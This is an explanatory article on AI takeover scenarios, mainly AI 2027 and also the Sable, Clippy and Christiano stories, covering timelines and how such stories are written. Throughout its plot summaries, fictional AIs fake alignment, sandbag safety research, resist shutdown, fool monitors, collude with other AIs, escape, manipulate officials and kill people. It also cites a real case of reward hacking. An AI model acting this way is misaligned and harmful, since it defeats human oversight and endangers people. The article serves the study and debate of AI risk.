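# AI takeover scenarios over a two-year horizon: how such stories are built and what they show

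## What is an AI takeover scenario?

An AI takeover scenario is a dated, step-by-step story of a possible future in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain control over the world's main decisions and resources, and people cannot take that control back. Forecasters and safety researchers write such stories to make a general worry specific enough to argue with. The best known is *AI 2027* (2025), by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, as its AI systems take over the company's research and then escape human control. In fast scenarios like this one, people lose the ability to change course about two years after the stage when AI merely helps researchers.

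### The basic terms

An AI takeover differs from ordinary dependence on machines in that people cannot undo it. An airline that lets software draw up its crew rosters depends on the software, but its managers can change the rules or go back to the old system. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses the same criterion, counting people as permanently disempowered only if they lose both their influence over important decisions and every realistic means of restoring it. A country's people would meet that criterion if AI systems ran its ministries and army and a newly elected government had no way to change policy, even if nobody had died. In the darker ending of *AI 2027*, the AI does kill almost everyone, but Eli Lifland put the chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans below 50% in an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026).

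"Loss of control" is a looser term than "takeover". According to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the International AI Safety Report 2026 uses it for cases where at least one AI system operates beyond anyone's control, which people might still reverse with some difficulty. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) goes further by defining control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this definition, people can lose some control to quite simple AI without any AI gaining control. For example, a faulty ordering system that left a city's shops empty would count. A takeover is therefore an extreme case of loss of control, and most cases fall far short of it.

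An AI system is *misaligned* if its goals or habits differ from those its developer meant to instil. *AI 2027* cites a real case in which models tampered with the system that graded them during one of OpenAI's training runs to get higher scores. Researchers caught them partly because the models had written "let's hack" in their reasoning. OpenAI wanted the models to solve the tasks, but the training rewarded them for high scores. A misaligned system need not be hostile. One of the fictional models in *AI 2027* only tries to look good to its overseers, while its successor knowingly works against them, and both are misaligned.

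*Transformative AI* is AI that changes the economy and the balance of power at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The definition depends on the AI's effects, regardless of how intelligent it is. According to *AI 2027*, the world economy now doubles roughly every twenty years. AI that shortened the doubling time to one year would certainly qualify.

*Superintelligence* means AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not count, because it can only play chess. Lifland's working test for "much better" is that the gap between the AI and the best human must be twice the gap between the best human and the median human. If the median person scored 100 on some scale and the best person 200, a superintelligence would have to score 400, and it would need a comparable lead in every other cognitive task.

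An *intelligence explosion* is rapid growth in AI ability caused by AI doing the research that improves AI. Each better system speeds up the work on its successor. *AI 2027* measures this with a *progress multiplier*, which is how many times faster AI algorithms improve with AI help than with human researchers alone. In the scenario, the company OpenBrain reaches a multiplier of 10 in June 2027 and makes nearly a year of ordinary algorithmic progress every month. The multiplier is a relative speed, so progress can soon run out even when the multiplier is high. *AI 2027* gives the example of a multiplier of 100 in a field where the cost of training a given model had been halving every year. The cost would then halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times before it hit hard limits.

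*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) combines these ideas into an argument. An intelligence explosion would produce AI systems that can outsmart people. Many of those systems would act as if they were pursuing goals, and if those goals conflicted with human interests, the systems might prefer to be fully in control. A system that could work this out could also fake good behaviour during training and gain power later. Each step is conditional, and the argument includes no dates.

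For a long time, most writers on the subject discussed takeover in general terms. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) analysed the routes to machine superintelligence and the dangers of each, and in 2022 the researcher Ajeya Cotra argued that the easiest path to transformative AI probably leads to takeover unless developers take specific countermeasures. Kokotajlo had already written a year-by-year story, "What 2026 Looks Like", in August 2021. Lifland told the AXRP podcast that the *AI 2027* team wanted to fill a gap, because plenty of people said some sort of takeover could happen but were "not really gaming out" what it would look like. The team began drafting in early 2024 and ran about 25 tabletop exercises, role-played games in which people act as governments, companies and AIs in an unfolding crisis. It published its scenario in April 2025, and other long narratives followed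 within months.

### What a scenario claims

Two stories can share a plot and still make quite different claims, and evidence that would sink one may leave the other untouched.

*AI 2027* is a predictive scenario. Its authors call it their best guess and say they aimed for predictive accuracy. According to Lifland, the team tried to depict what it thought most likely on the large questions, such as timing, misalignment and the role of government, and then filled in details that it knew were individually improbable. For instance, any specific guess about an AI's goals is likely to be wrong, and Lifland recalls that the goals the team gave the fictional AI had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance.

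A wrong trend is much stronger evidence against such a story than a wrong detail. AI 2027 gives numbers that readers can check, such as annual revenue of $35 billion for the leading AI company in 2026. It describes its forecasts through the end of that year as much better grounded than the later ones, because they extend existing trends. It also says the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic" if the first AIs to automate AI research still did their thinking in mostly faithful English, because people would notice misalignment much more easily. Delays are harder to judge, since AI 2027 considers it plausible that the decisive year of progress could go up to five times slower or faster than depicted. One late milestone is therefore weak evidence against the scenario, but a series of them should count against it.

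In *Resources for Part II*, the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that the book's extinction story "isn't a prediction". Each choice they made in writing it may be plausible, they say, but a few such choices are enough to make the whole path very unlikely. A story of this type can show that a route to disaster exists, and a date passing without disaster would not refute that. To refute it, a critic has to find a step that could not happen, then show that nothing else could have done the same job. This is hard because Yudkowsky and Soares offer alternatives at several points.

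But the book's title claims far more than that a takeover could happen. The book argues that the outcome is easier to predict than the events leading to it, because many different sequences of events would produce it. One story cannot establish this, however convincing it is. The claim has to rest on the book's arguments, and evidence against it would include alignment methods that keep working on systems smarter than their overseers, or good reasons to think that people could defeat a misaligned AI. A review in Lawfare calls the thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman AI.

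A prescriptive scenario describes what its author thinks *should* happen. In *AI 2040*, by AI Futures Project, the organisation behind *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. The organisation calls this "a recommendation, not a prediction". Axios' *First look* (2026) reported the central deal as a "verified slowdown". Evidence that the plan would fail when tried, or that nobody in a position to carry it out ever would do so, shows that it is a bad plan, but the mere fact that governments ignore it does not. One reader objected along these lines under the announcement, saying that the story assumes political leaders will have adopted the safety community's view of AI by 2028 and omits the possibility that Washington simply seizes the AI companies. The organisation had invited this sort of test. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025), which it published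 while working on the plan, argues that many policy proposals fail when someone tries to write a plausible story in which they make the world better.

Readers can easily mistake part of a scenario for a recommendation. *AI 2027* has a *branch point*, a moment at which a different decision leads to a different ending. A committee votes on whether to keep using an AI that may be working against the company, OpenBrain. In one ending OpenBrain races on, and in the other it slows down and humans stay in control. Its authors say that the hopeful ending is not advice, though it looks like it, and that they disagree with many of the choices made in both branches.

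Some scenario sets are written without any claim that the scenarios are likely or desirable. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, wrote the five stories in *The future of AI*, which range from a new slump in AI to an intelligence explosion, so that officials could test their policies against each. A critic of such a set would need to point to an important future that none of its stories resembles.

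### Most likely year and median year

The *AI 2027* team thought 2027 was the single most likely year, their *modal year*, for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they take to mean AI better than top human experts at practically every cognitive task. Their *median years*, by which they thought AGI was as likely as not to have arrived, were all later, ranging from 2028 to 2035, according to Kokotajlo and Lifland in *AI 2027*. The title led many readers to think, mistakenly, that the team expected superhuman AI in 2027 and would be surprised by anything else.

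An invented forecast shows how the mode and the median come apart.

| Year of arrival | Chance of arrival in this period | Chance of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 4% | 4% |
| 2027 | 20% | 24% |
| 2028 | 15% | 39% |
| 2029 | 10% | 49% |
| 2030 | 8% | 57% |
| 2031 | 7% | 64% |
| 2032–2035 | 18% | 82% |
| After 2035, or never | 18% | 100% |

The most likely single year, or mode, is 2027, but the cumulative probability doesn't pass 50% until 2030, which is the median. Someone who holds this forecast can truthfully call 2027 the most likely year while giving a 76% chance that the event comes later or not at all. This lopsided shape is natural for a technology that may be close, because the event can come only a little earlier than expected, while an unforeseen obstacle could delay it for decades.

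Long tails also mean that the median times for each stage do not add up to the median time to AGI, as Lifland pointed out on AXRP. Lifland's median dates for an AI that fully automates coding and for AGI were three years apart, but the median estimate of the time between the two events was only about 1.25 years. A very long delay at either stage pushes AGI back, so subtracting one median date from the other does not give the median time between them.

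*AI 2027* uses the year 2027 because it was Kokotajlo's median forecast when the writing began. By publication his median had slipped to 2028, but the date stayed because 2027 was still the year he considered most likely and, as co-author Scott Alexander admitted in *Introducing AI 2027*, "because it would be annoying to change".

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists articles in the Guardian, the Independent, Inc and the Daily Mirror that misreported the team's views. Some implied that the team had been confident of 2027. Others compared the old mode with a new median and reported the difference as a change of mind. For example, if the median of the forecaster in the table moves from 2030 to 2031, a journalist who takes 2027 for the old forecast will report a slip of four years instead of one.

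The newspapers were wrong, but the mistake was easy to make because the title included the year and the authors at first explained only in a footnote that the story showed "something like our mode". They moved this explanation to the foreword in November 2025. The AI Futures Project concedes that it had not displayed its old medians prominently, and Lifland accepts that the name helped focus attention on the date.

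### The two-year horizon

A takeover scenario has to specify when the period of rapid AI progress begins and how long it lasts. The two-year horizon is the length of that period. In *AI 2027*, it begins in early 2026, when AI help makes OpenBrain's algorithmic research 50% faster, a progress multiplier of 1.5. The multiplier reaches 3 in January 2027 and about 50 in September. Superintelligence arrives in December 2027, just under two years after the period begins. The narrator says that month was probably the last in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their own future.

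The physical takeover comes later. Robot factories multiply through 2028 and 2029, and the AI turns on the population in 2030. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, asked why such a capable AI would wait so long. Lifland answered that the team had no strong view on exactly how long it would wait. He said the AI would have little to lose by waiting, since people were very unlikely to regain control, and it would want to be sure that its industry could run without them. Meanwhile, most people in the story live well, with new medicines and generous incomes.

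Counting to 2030 would therefore overstate how long people have to act. The earlier date, December 2027, is the one that matters for any decision, but it is much less definite. Nothing happens that month that a person living through it could recognise as the end of human control, and the authors think people could probably still have "pulled the plug" then if they had tried. The date expresses a judgement that they would not try, and that soon afterwards trying would not work. A reader who expects governments to become alarmed sooner can accept every technical step and still put the point of no return a year or more later.

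The two-year horizon isn't tied to particular dates and could start in 2028 or 2032. The events could also take longer. In *AI 2027*, the passage from fully automated coding to superintelligence takes nine months. By the time of the interview, Lifland's median estimate for it was two years, with a one-in-five chance that it takes more than ten. Lifland does expect an early start and a short passage to go together. If AI masters coding soon, it will have done so with comparatively little computing power and few new ideas, and the remaining steps will then probably need less of both.

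## What happens in the best-known scenarios?

Most of *AI 2027* takes place inside one company, OpenBrain, which is three to nine months ahead of its American rivals. It wants to stay ahead of them and of China, so it trains its models primarily to do AI research. Each model helps build the next, from Agent-0, which is on sale in late 2025, to Agent-5, and OpenBrain's staff understand each one less well than the last.

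### From Agent-1 to Agent-3

Agent-1 is a very good programmer and also a good hacker, because the same training teaches both skills. OpenBrain trains it to follow a written list of goals and rules called the Spec. The researchers can watch the model's behavior, but they can't check whether it has adopted the rules or only learned to look as if it has. Agent-1 often tells them what they want to hear, and in a few staged tests it hides evidence that it failed at a task. By late 2026 a cheaper version, Agent-1-mini, is on sale. Junior programmers are struggling to find work, and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington.

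China has about 12% of the world's computing power for AI, and its best company, DeepCent, is six months behind OpenBrain. In mid-2026 the General Secretary, who has always preferred factories to software, nationalises Chinese AI research. He gathers the researchers around DeepCent and builds a giant data centre beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant. His intelligence services think they can steal one of OpenBrain's models, but perhaps only once, since OpenBrain will tighten its security afterwards. They can steal Agent-1 now or wait for a better model, but by then OpenBrain may be too secure to steal from.

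They wait for Agent-2, which arrives in January 2027 and never really finishes its training, because OpenBrain updates its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, every day. The safety team finds that Agent-2, if it got out, might be able to break into other servers, copy itself onto them and avoid detection, though the tests don't show that it would want to. OpenBrain decides not to release the model and tells only a few dozen government officials what it can do, but the Chinese spies inside the company also know.

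In February OpenBrain presents Agent-2 to the government. Someone suggests nationalising the company, but the President's advisers, who come from the tech industry, talk him out of it. Soon afterwards Chinese spies copy Agent-2's weights with the help of an insider. A copy of Agent-1 that monitors network traffic spots the transfer and raises the alarm, but the theft succeeds. The President retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little damage because the Chinese have cut their new data centre off from outside networks. Both countries move forces around Taiwan.

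The theft affects every later decision in the story, because anyone who proposes slowing down now has to explain why China would not take the lead.

In March two breakthroughs produce Agent-3. Earlier models reasoned by writing notes to themselves in English, which researchers could read. Agent-3 instead passes itself long strings of numbers, called "neuralese", which researchers can't read, so they have to ask the model what it was thinking. The second breakthrough is a training loop. OpenBrain has the model use a lot of computing power to solve a hard problem, trains a new version to reach the same answer quickly, and then starts the new version on harder problems. OpenBrain is soon running 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which together do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers, each working at 30 times normal speed.

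The safety team spends the spring testing Agent-3. It sometimes makes up data before its honesty training, and does so less as the training goes on. The team can't tell whether it has become more honest or better at lying. Readers learn from a side note that Agent-3 only tries to look good to its overseers and isn't plotting against them, but the characters never find this out.

Meanwhile, fewer people are left who might object. In May the government requires security clearances, and OpenBrain sidelines or dismisses employees who sympathise with the AI safety movement, fearing they will talk to the press. OpenBrain had promised to show its models to Britain's AI safety institute before deploying them, but it decides that only a public release counts as deployment and doesn't tell the British government about Agent-3. By June most of OpenBrain's human staff have nothing useful left to do,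 and a researcher who proposes an experiment is likely to get an immediate report that the AIs tried it three weeks ago and it didn't work.

In July OpenBrain announces that it has achieved AGI and releases a smaller model, Agent-3-mini. Companies almost stop hiring programmers. One American in ten considers an AI a close friend, and 60% disapprove of OpenBrain. The White House, now alarmed, draws up plans to hand rival companies' data centres to OpenBrain if America's lead is in danger, and asks the Pentagon how it would attack Chinese data centres. A much smaller group of officials considers what to do if an AI goes rogue, and agrees with OpenBrain on an emergency shutdown system for data centres. China, which fears that it is losing, approaches American diplomats about an arms control treaty but makes no progress.

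### Agent-4 and the committee's vote

Agent-4 arrives in September. Each copy is better at AI research than any human, and OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies. OpenBrain rewarded it in training for success at difficult tasks but could check its honesty only in a narrow range of cases, so Agent-4 ends up with goals that differ from the Spec. Roughly, it wants to keep doing research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid being shut down, and it cares about people as little as most people care about insects.

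Unlike the AIs in many other takeover stories, Agent-4 does not try to escape, because it doesn't need to. OpenBrain will keep giving Agent-4 more responsibility, and will let it design Agent-5, as long as it appears loyal. Agent-5 is supposed to obey the Spec, but Agent-4 plans to make it loyal to Agent-4 instead. Until then, Agent-4 does most of its work properly, holding back only on research that would lead OpenBrain to replace it and on the small part of alignment research (the effort to give AIs the goals their developers intend) that might expose it.

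Agent-3, which supervises Agent-4, notices that when the testers add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some alignment tasks, as if they had been putting effort into doing them badly. The safety team also has probes, tools that infer what a model is thinking about from its internal activity. The probes suggest that Agent-4 thinks about deception and takeover a good deal, sometimes during unrelated work. But the probes also give false alarms, and none of this evidence is conclusive.

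The safety researchers write a memo urging OpenBrain to shelve Agent-4, bring back Agent-3 and use it to design a successor that people can understand, even if it is less capable. By now Agent-4 runs much of the company's daily business, including its cybersecurity. OpenBrain's leaders take the memo seriously, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind.

In October a whistleblower leaks the memo to the New York Times. Congress issues subpoenas, and European leaders accuse the United States of creating a rogue AI. The White House, already uneasy about OpenBrain's growing power, sets up an Oversight Committee of government officials and company leaders.

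The safety researchers tell the committee that the whole project now depends on Agent-4, and that if their concerns about it are right, continuing could end in an AI takeover. Other researchers and executives reply that nothing has been proved and that a pause would lose America its lead. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and closer monitoring while work continues at almost full speed. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

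### The race ending

OpenBrain edits the Spec and retrains Agent-4 a little, and the warning signs disappear. The underlying problem remains, and Agent-4 now hides it more carefully.

Agent-4 then faces the same problem its makers did, because it has to build a successor that shares its goals. It has competing drives and isn't sure what its goals are. It puts that question off and designs Agent-5 with a single aim, to make the world safe for Agent-4. When the researchers ask about its work, it says the subject is too complicated for humans and gives needlessly confusing explanations. They become more suspicious and write more memos, which the company ignores.

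By November, Agent-4 understands its own workings well enough to rewrite them in a cleaner form, creating Agent-5. OpenBrain hesitates, then deploys it internally. Older models are still supposed to monitor Agent-5, but Agent-2 and Agent-3 can't keep up, and Agent-4 is on its side. Agent-5 also designed much of the monitoring system. It learns from the company's email and chat messages what evidence would make the Oversight Committee stop, and makes sure the committee never sees any.

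The General Secretary tries again for a treaty. Chinese safety researchers have convinced him that misalignment is a real danger, and he offers the Americans large concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders argue to the President that he has no reason to stop when he is winning, and he agrees.

In December, cabinet members, generals and the most powerful members of Congress get access to Agent-5, and almost all of them use it for hours every day. It lobbies as a human lobbyist would, only much better; the authors deliberately gave it no power to hypnotise people. It slants its advice, tells one senator what another wants in return for a vote, and might blackmail a stubborn official if it were certain of getting away with it. A few people warn that it is gathering power, but others ignore the warnings because they remember earlier scares about AI that came to nothing.

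OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public in 2028, after producing a safety case, which is a documented argument that the model would always refuse malicious requests. Millions lose their jobs, but copies of Agent-5 in the government manage the change so well that people are happy to be replaced. People mock AI safety researchers because the disasters they predicted haven't happened.

Only the Chinese AI, DeepCent-2, understands what is going on, because Agent-5 is doing what DeepCent-2 would do in its place. DeepCent-2 is misaligned too, though with somewhat different goals. The two AIs agree to support each other against the humans.

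Each AI then tells its own country's military that the other side is building terrifying weapons. American commanders, who had been reluctant to take humans out of military decisions, now agree to it. Both governments open special economic zones, where the usual regulations don't apply and an AI plans the factories. Agent-5 directs every detail of the construction workers' work through their phones and augmented-reality glasses. Some of the factories make consumer goods and some make weapons, but most of the new capacity goes into building more factories. By the end of 2028, the factories are making a million robots a month.

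In 2029 the two AIs arrange a peace in which each country will replace its own AI with a shared successor, Consensus-1, whose supposed goal is for both nations to flourish. International monitors watch as America replaces the chips that ran Agent-5. Consensus-1's actual goals are a compromise between those of the two misaligned AIs, and once it is in place no other AI can challenge it. Most people who still have jobs do them only for show. Everyone knows that the AIs could overpower them, but people grow more trusting with each week that nothing happens.

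By early 2030 the robot economy has filled its zones and much of the ocean. Consensus-1 easily gets permission to expand into the areas where people live. It builds around the people there for about three months, then decides they are too much in the way. In mid-2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons, and drones hunt down the survivors. Robots scan the brains of the dead and store copies in case they are ever useful. The Earth becomes a vast research complex, where engineered creatures that look a little like people sit in offices and approve of everything the machines do.

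### The slowdown ending

The other ending starts from the same meeting, but the vote is 6–4 for slowing down. OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running at first but locks the memory bank that its copies share, so they have to message each other in English. It also brings in several dozen outside researchers.

The researchers take frozen versions of Agent-4 from different weeks, isolate them and ask each one the same questions about its work. Every version claims that the research is too complicated to explain. When the researchers press for details, the versions contradict one another. The researchers learn that Agent-4 had largely worked out how to read an AI's thoughts and had kept this secret so that it could use the method on Agent-5. OpenBrain now has the proof it lacked in September and shuts Agent-4 down.

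OpenBrain replaces Agent-4 with Safer-1, which has to reason in English. Safer-1 speeds up research only about twentyfold, compared with seventyfold for Agent-4, and it is still misaligned. But people can read its reasoning, so it can't plot for long without being caught. The researchers try many training methods, each time comparing the model's actual thoughts with the Spec. By January 2028 they have Safer-2, which does share the goals in the Spec. Safer-2 helps to build Safer-3, whose successor, Safer-4, becomes the first superintelligence in April. By then the AIs have written most of the evidence that they are safe. Some of the alignment team beg for more time, but they are refused because DeepCent is close behind.

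OpenBrain loses its lead because of the slowdown, and the President uses his legal powers to restore it. He effectively shuts down the AI projects of the five next-largest American companies and has most of their computing power sold to OpenBrain. The enlarged Oversight Committee, made up of executives and officials including the President, now controls the most powerful technology in the world. Some members daydream about using it to seize power, but they hold back partly because they don't trust their allies and partly because every member can see what the others have asked the AI.

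China never solves the alignment problem. In July 2028 DeepCent-2 secretly contacts Safer-4, admits that it doesn't care about China, and offers to betray the country. Safer-4 reports the conversation accurately to the White House. The two AIs agree that DeepCent-2 will get a share of the resources in space and that Safer-4 can do largely as it likes on Earth. A treaty that gives both governments much of what they want hides the bargain. In 2030 pro-democracy protests break out in China. The government tries to suppress them, but its own AI sabotages the attempt, and a bloodless coup follows. Most of the world joins a federation that the United States controls.

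In this ending, people keep control of AI, though possibly only a very small number do. The story leaves open whether the committee ever gives up its power.

### Sable

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, tells a story with fewer characters and almost no politics. A company called Galvanic has built an AI, Sable, which remembers what it has done, doesn't reason in any human language and gets smarter the more chips it runs on. Before releasing Sable, Galvanic runs it overnight on an enormous number of chips to work on famous unsolved math problems.

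That night Sable thinks about its own position as well as the mathematics. It has goals that its makers never intended, and it realises that it could achieve more of them if it were free. Knowing that Galvanic will keep training it, Sable steers its own thinking to make later copies likely to follow the same plan. In the morning the staff are impressed by the model and see no cause for concern. Galvanic sells access to it, and copies of Sable go to work in many companies.

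One of them steals the weights and sets up a version of Sable that Galvanic doesn't know about. The escaped Sable steals money, rents computers and finds people to work for it, many of whom don't know that their employer is an AI. It interferes with other companies' AI projects so that no rival can appear. It would like to make itself much smarter but, like Agent-4, it can't yet be sure that a smarter version would want the same things.

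To buy time, Sable releases an engineered disease that gives huge numbers of people cancer. The survivors need AI to design their treatments and robots to do the work of the dead, so they willingly give Sable chips and factories. They believe the AI is helping them through the catastrophe and don't know that it caused the disease. Eventually Sable works out how to improve itself safely and becomes a superintelligence that no longer needs people. Its machines spread across the planet and use it up, and humanity dies out.

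### Clippy

Gwern Branwen's short story "It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World" (2022) came out before ChatGPT and has the fastest plot of the five compared here. Branwen, an independent writer and researcher, filled it with links to real machine-learning papers to show where its fictional technology came from.

The story begins with a researcher at MoogleBook, an invented tech giant. Irritated by a reviewer's request for extra experiments, the researcher starts another run of a program that evolves neural networks by trial and error. One of the networks turns out to be far more capable than anyone expected, and nobody is watching closely. Its training data includes an old web page about an AI that turns on its makers so that it can manufacture paperclips. The AI is called Clippy, a joke about the talking paperclip in Microsoft Office. While trying to work out what it is and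 how to get the highest possible reward, the network considers that it might be Clippy, sees that a Clippy would seize control of its own reward, and starts to behave like one.

Clippy escapes through ordinary security holes and copies itself onto computers across the internet. The early stages look like another outbreak of computer crime. By the time anyone suspects an AI, there are too many copies to remove, and they are working together. The story ends with humanity destroyed. No government or committee ever has to decide whether to trust Clippy, because none of them knows it exists until it is too late to act.

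### Christiano's rogue agents

Paul Christiano set out the most recent of these scenarios in November 2026, in three public lectures in Toronto and a long podcast interview. He had led alignment research at OpenAI, later ran AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, and had just joined OpenAI's board.

The story starts with AI companies handing more and more of their own research to AI. In the interview excerpts in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano's main short-term worry is that this automation rapidly increases both the amount and the quality of the work that goes into building the next systems. He thinks the companies would probably lose the ability to control what they were producing at some point in the process. In the lectures, he described AI going from fairly moderate effects to superhuman ability in just a few months, as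 reported in Gibbs (2026), *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*.

The next events resemble a much larger version of an incident earlier in 2026 involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) describes a swarm of rogue agents working inside an AI company that gains effective control of the company. The agents then copy themselves outside the company, and soon billions of copies, all more capable than people, take over the infrastructure that runs on the internet. After that they overthrow the US government. Christiano stresses that the timing is very uncertain but thinks all of this could happen within six to twelve months.

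The government tries to fight back in this version. Christiano told his Toronto audience that an AI in such a conflict could recruit human allies and set people with different aims against each other. It could also spread confusion if the authorities took drastic steps to shut it down. According to Gibbs, Christiano imagined a person in the street who can't tell whether an AI is causing the trouble or a government or tech company is abusing its power. Unlike Agent-5, which wins over the people in charge and never faces an open attempt to stop it, Christiano's agents survive such an attempt, partly because the public doesn't know whom to believe.

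The companies have the best chance to prevent all this, early on, while they can still slow down. But Christiano worries that this would not be enough. In Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he says that if a company built a very powerful AI and then held it back for safety reasons, there is a good chance that the system, or the techniques behind it, would leak or be stolen. A foreign government could then continue the work. Such a theft could come in the middle of the intelligence explosion and take away the option of stopping, whereas the theft in *AI 2027* comes early and mainly gives the Americans a reason to hurry.

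Christiano doesn't commit to one ending. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, either during the takeover or soon afterwards if the survivors couldn't keep their surroundings habitable.

The researcher Ajeya Cotra has described a similar scenario with a different last step. In the passage that *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (Steckler, 2026) quotes from her, a rogue swarm gains control of an AI company and the development of future AI. By then, governments and militaries may fully depend on that company's systems, and this dependence lets the swarm seize power.

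### The plots side by side

| Story | Starting point | How long it takes | Who could have stopped it, and when | How power changes hands | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | A company uses AI to speed up its own AI research | About two years to loss of control, and two and a half more to the killing | The Oversight Committee in October 2027; officials could probably still pull the plug that December | Leaders trust the AI's advice and give it more and more authority | The AI kills nearly everyone in 2030 |
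| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | The same | Superintelligence in April 2028 | The committee does stop Agent-4 in October 2027 | A small group of executives and officials controls the AI | People survive and prosper, but a few of them may rule for good |
| Sable | A company runs a new AI overnight on a huge number of chips | No fixed timetable | Galvanic, before it sells access to the model | The AI escapes, secretly causes a plague, and people hand it resources to fight the plague | Humanity dies out |
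| Clippy | A researcher runs a routine experiment | The fastest of the five | The researcher or MoogleBook, before the network gets out | The AI spreads across the internet before anyone knows it exists | The AI destroys humanity |
| Christiano's scenario | AI companies automate their own research | Possibly 6–12 months | The AI companies, by slowing down before the agents gain control | Agents take over their company, then the internet's infrastructure, then the government | AIs rule, and many people may die |

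## How is such a scenario written?

*AI 2027* was written without a particular ending in mind. The team says it wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then the next, and continued until the story ended. It then scrapped that draft and repeated the process.

### One period at a time

For 2025 and 2026, "AI 2027" mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores (results on standard tests) along straight lines. Training GPT-4 took about 70 times as much computation as GPT-3, and the scenario gives the fictional Agent-1 200 times as much as GPT-4. The authors still had to decide what a model of that size could do, who would buy it and how rivals would react.

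Extrapolating trends in a straight line becomes much less useful in 2027, when AI starts to speed up the research that produces the trends. From there the authors worked with milestones, such as an AI that can do the job of the best human programmer. They estimated how long human researchers alone would take to get from each milestone to the next, then shortened that time according to how much AI would help.

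By the autumn of 2027, the story's AIs are better than the best humans in most fields. The authors compare guessing their strategy to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. They guessed anyway because they thought the project would lose much of its value if they just asserted that such a clever system would find some way to win. They warn in side notes that the uncertainty is growing, but they narrate 2029 as confidently as 2026.

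Writers often have to go back and change earlier periods. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* gives an example from the same team's later work. The team wanted to write a scenario in which the United States and China agree to a pause before either has an AI that can outdo the best programmers. While writing it, they realised that each government would need a way to check that the other was complying, and that much of the technology for this didn't exist. So they added a crash programme earlier in the scenario to develop it. Someone who had only written "the two countries agree to a pause" might never have noticed the problem.

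The team wrote the race ending of *AI 2027* first, repeatedly asking what was most plausible. For the slowdown ending, they returned to the committee's vote and looked for the most likely path on which humans would stay in control. Because they fixed part of that outcome in advance, the two endings don't show how likely people are to survive a vote to slow down.

Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote the content. They also published research supplements on questions such as when the milestones would arrive, how fast AI would improve after that and what goals it might have. FutureSearch, an outside forecasting group, made its own forecasts of some of the same quantities. More than 100 people commented on drafts, including dozens of AI governance specialists and dozens of technical specialists. The readers thanked in AI Futures Project's *About Us* include Gary Marcus, a well-known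 critic of claims that AGI is close. The organisation offered $100 to anyone who found an error and $2,500 for a good rival scenario.

Scott Alexander, a popular blogger, joined as a part-time volunteer about six months before publication and rewrote the text to make it more engaging. The other authors say that "the fun parts of the story are his and the boring parts are ours." Alexander takes no credit for the forecast. In *Introducing AI 2027*, he suggests treating the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning he would expect only about one future in five to move faster. Readers can easily forget this caveat because vivid detail tends to make events seem more probable.

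People can try the method in an afternoon. At a 2024 workshop that Lifland helped run, participants wrote a story in five stages leading to superintelligence, then swapped stories in groups of three. According to *Scenario Forecasting Workshop*, each reader had to say when they would expect superintelligence if the story came true up to a given stage. The answers help show where two people disagree. If a reader's forecast doesn't change even after the first three stages come true, the disagreement must be about what happens later. Nearly all of the 23 people who gave feedback thought the workshop was a good use of their time, and they generally got more out of the writing than the discussion.

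### A worked example

An invented example shows how much of a scenario comes from a trend and how much the author has to add. Suppose someone starts writing in February 2026 and uses the trend in time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) cites measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. On software tasks, the best models had a time horizon of about 4 minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026. That 180-fold increase amounts to about seven and a half doublings in 23 months, or one roughly every three months.

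The author makes two assumptions:

- The time horizon keeps doubling every three months.
- Companies give a task to AI as soon as it succeeds half the time, because a failed attempt costs little.

The time horizon then reaches 24 hours in May and 48 hours in August, or three and six working days of eight hours each. The next six months might read like this:

> **May 2026.** The best model can finish a three-day programming job about half the time. Managers at one software company tell their engineers to give every such job to the AI first and redo only the failures. **August 2026.** The AI can now do jobs that would take a person six working days. The engineers spend most of their time checking its code and are falling behind, so the company gets a second AI to do the checking, and people look only at what it flags.

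The author based the length of the jobs and the decision to hand them over on the trend and the assumptions, and made up the rest. The engineers might have kept up with the checking. If they hadn't, the company could have hired more reviewers or given the AI less to do. Using a second AI to check the code is plausible, but it makes the next period much more dangerous, because an AI trying to hide something in its code would now mainly have to fool another AI.

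The assumptions were choices too. If the author had expected the doubling time to stretch to six months, the August model could only have done three-day jobs. The Government Office for Science also warns that the measurements come from specific tasks and don't imply the same autonomy in real work. An author who took this warning seriously might have had the AI struggle with the company's old and badly documented software. There would have been no backlog and no reason to bring in the second AI.

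### Tabletop exercises

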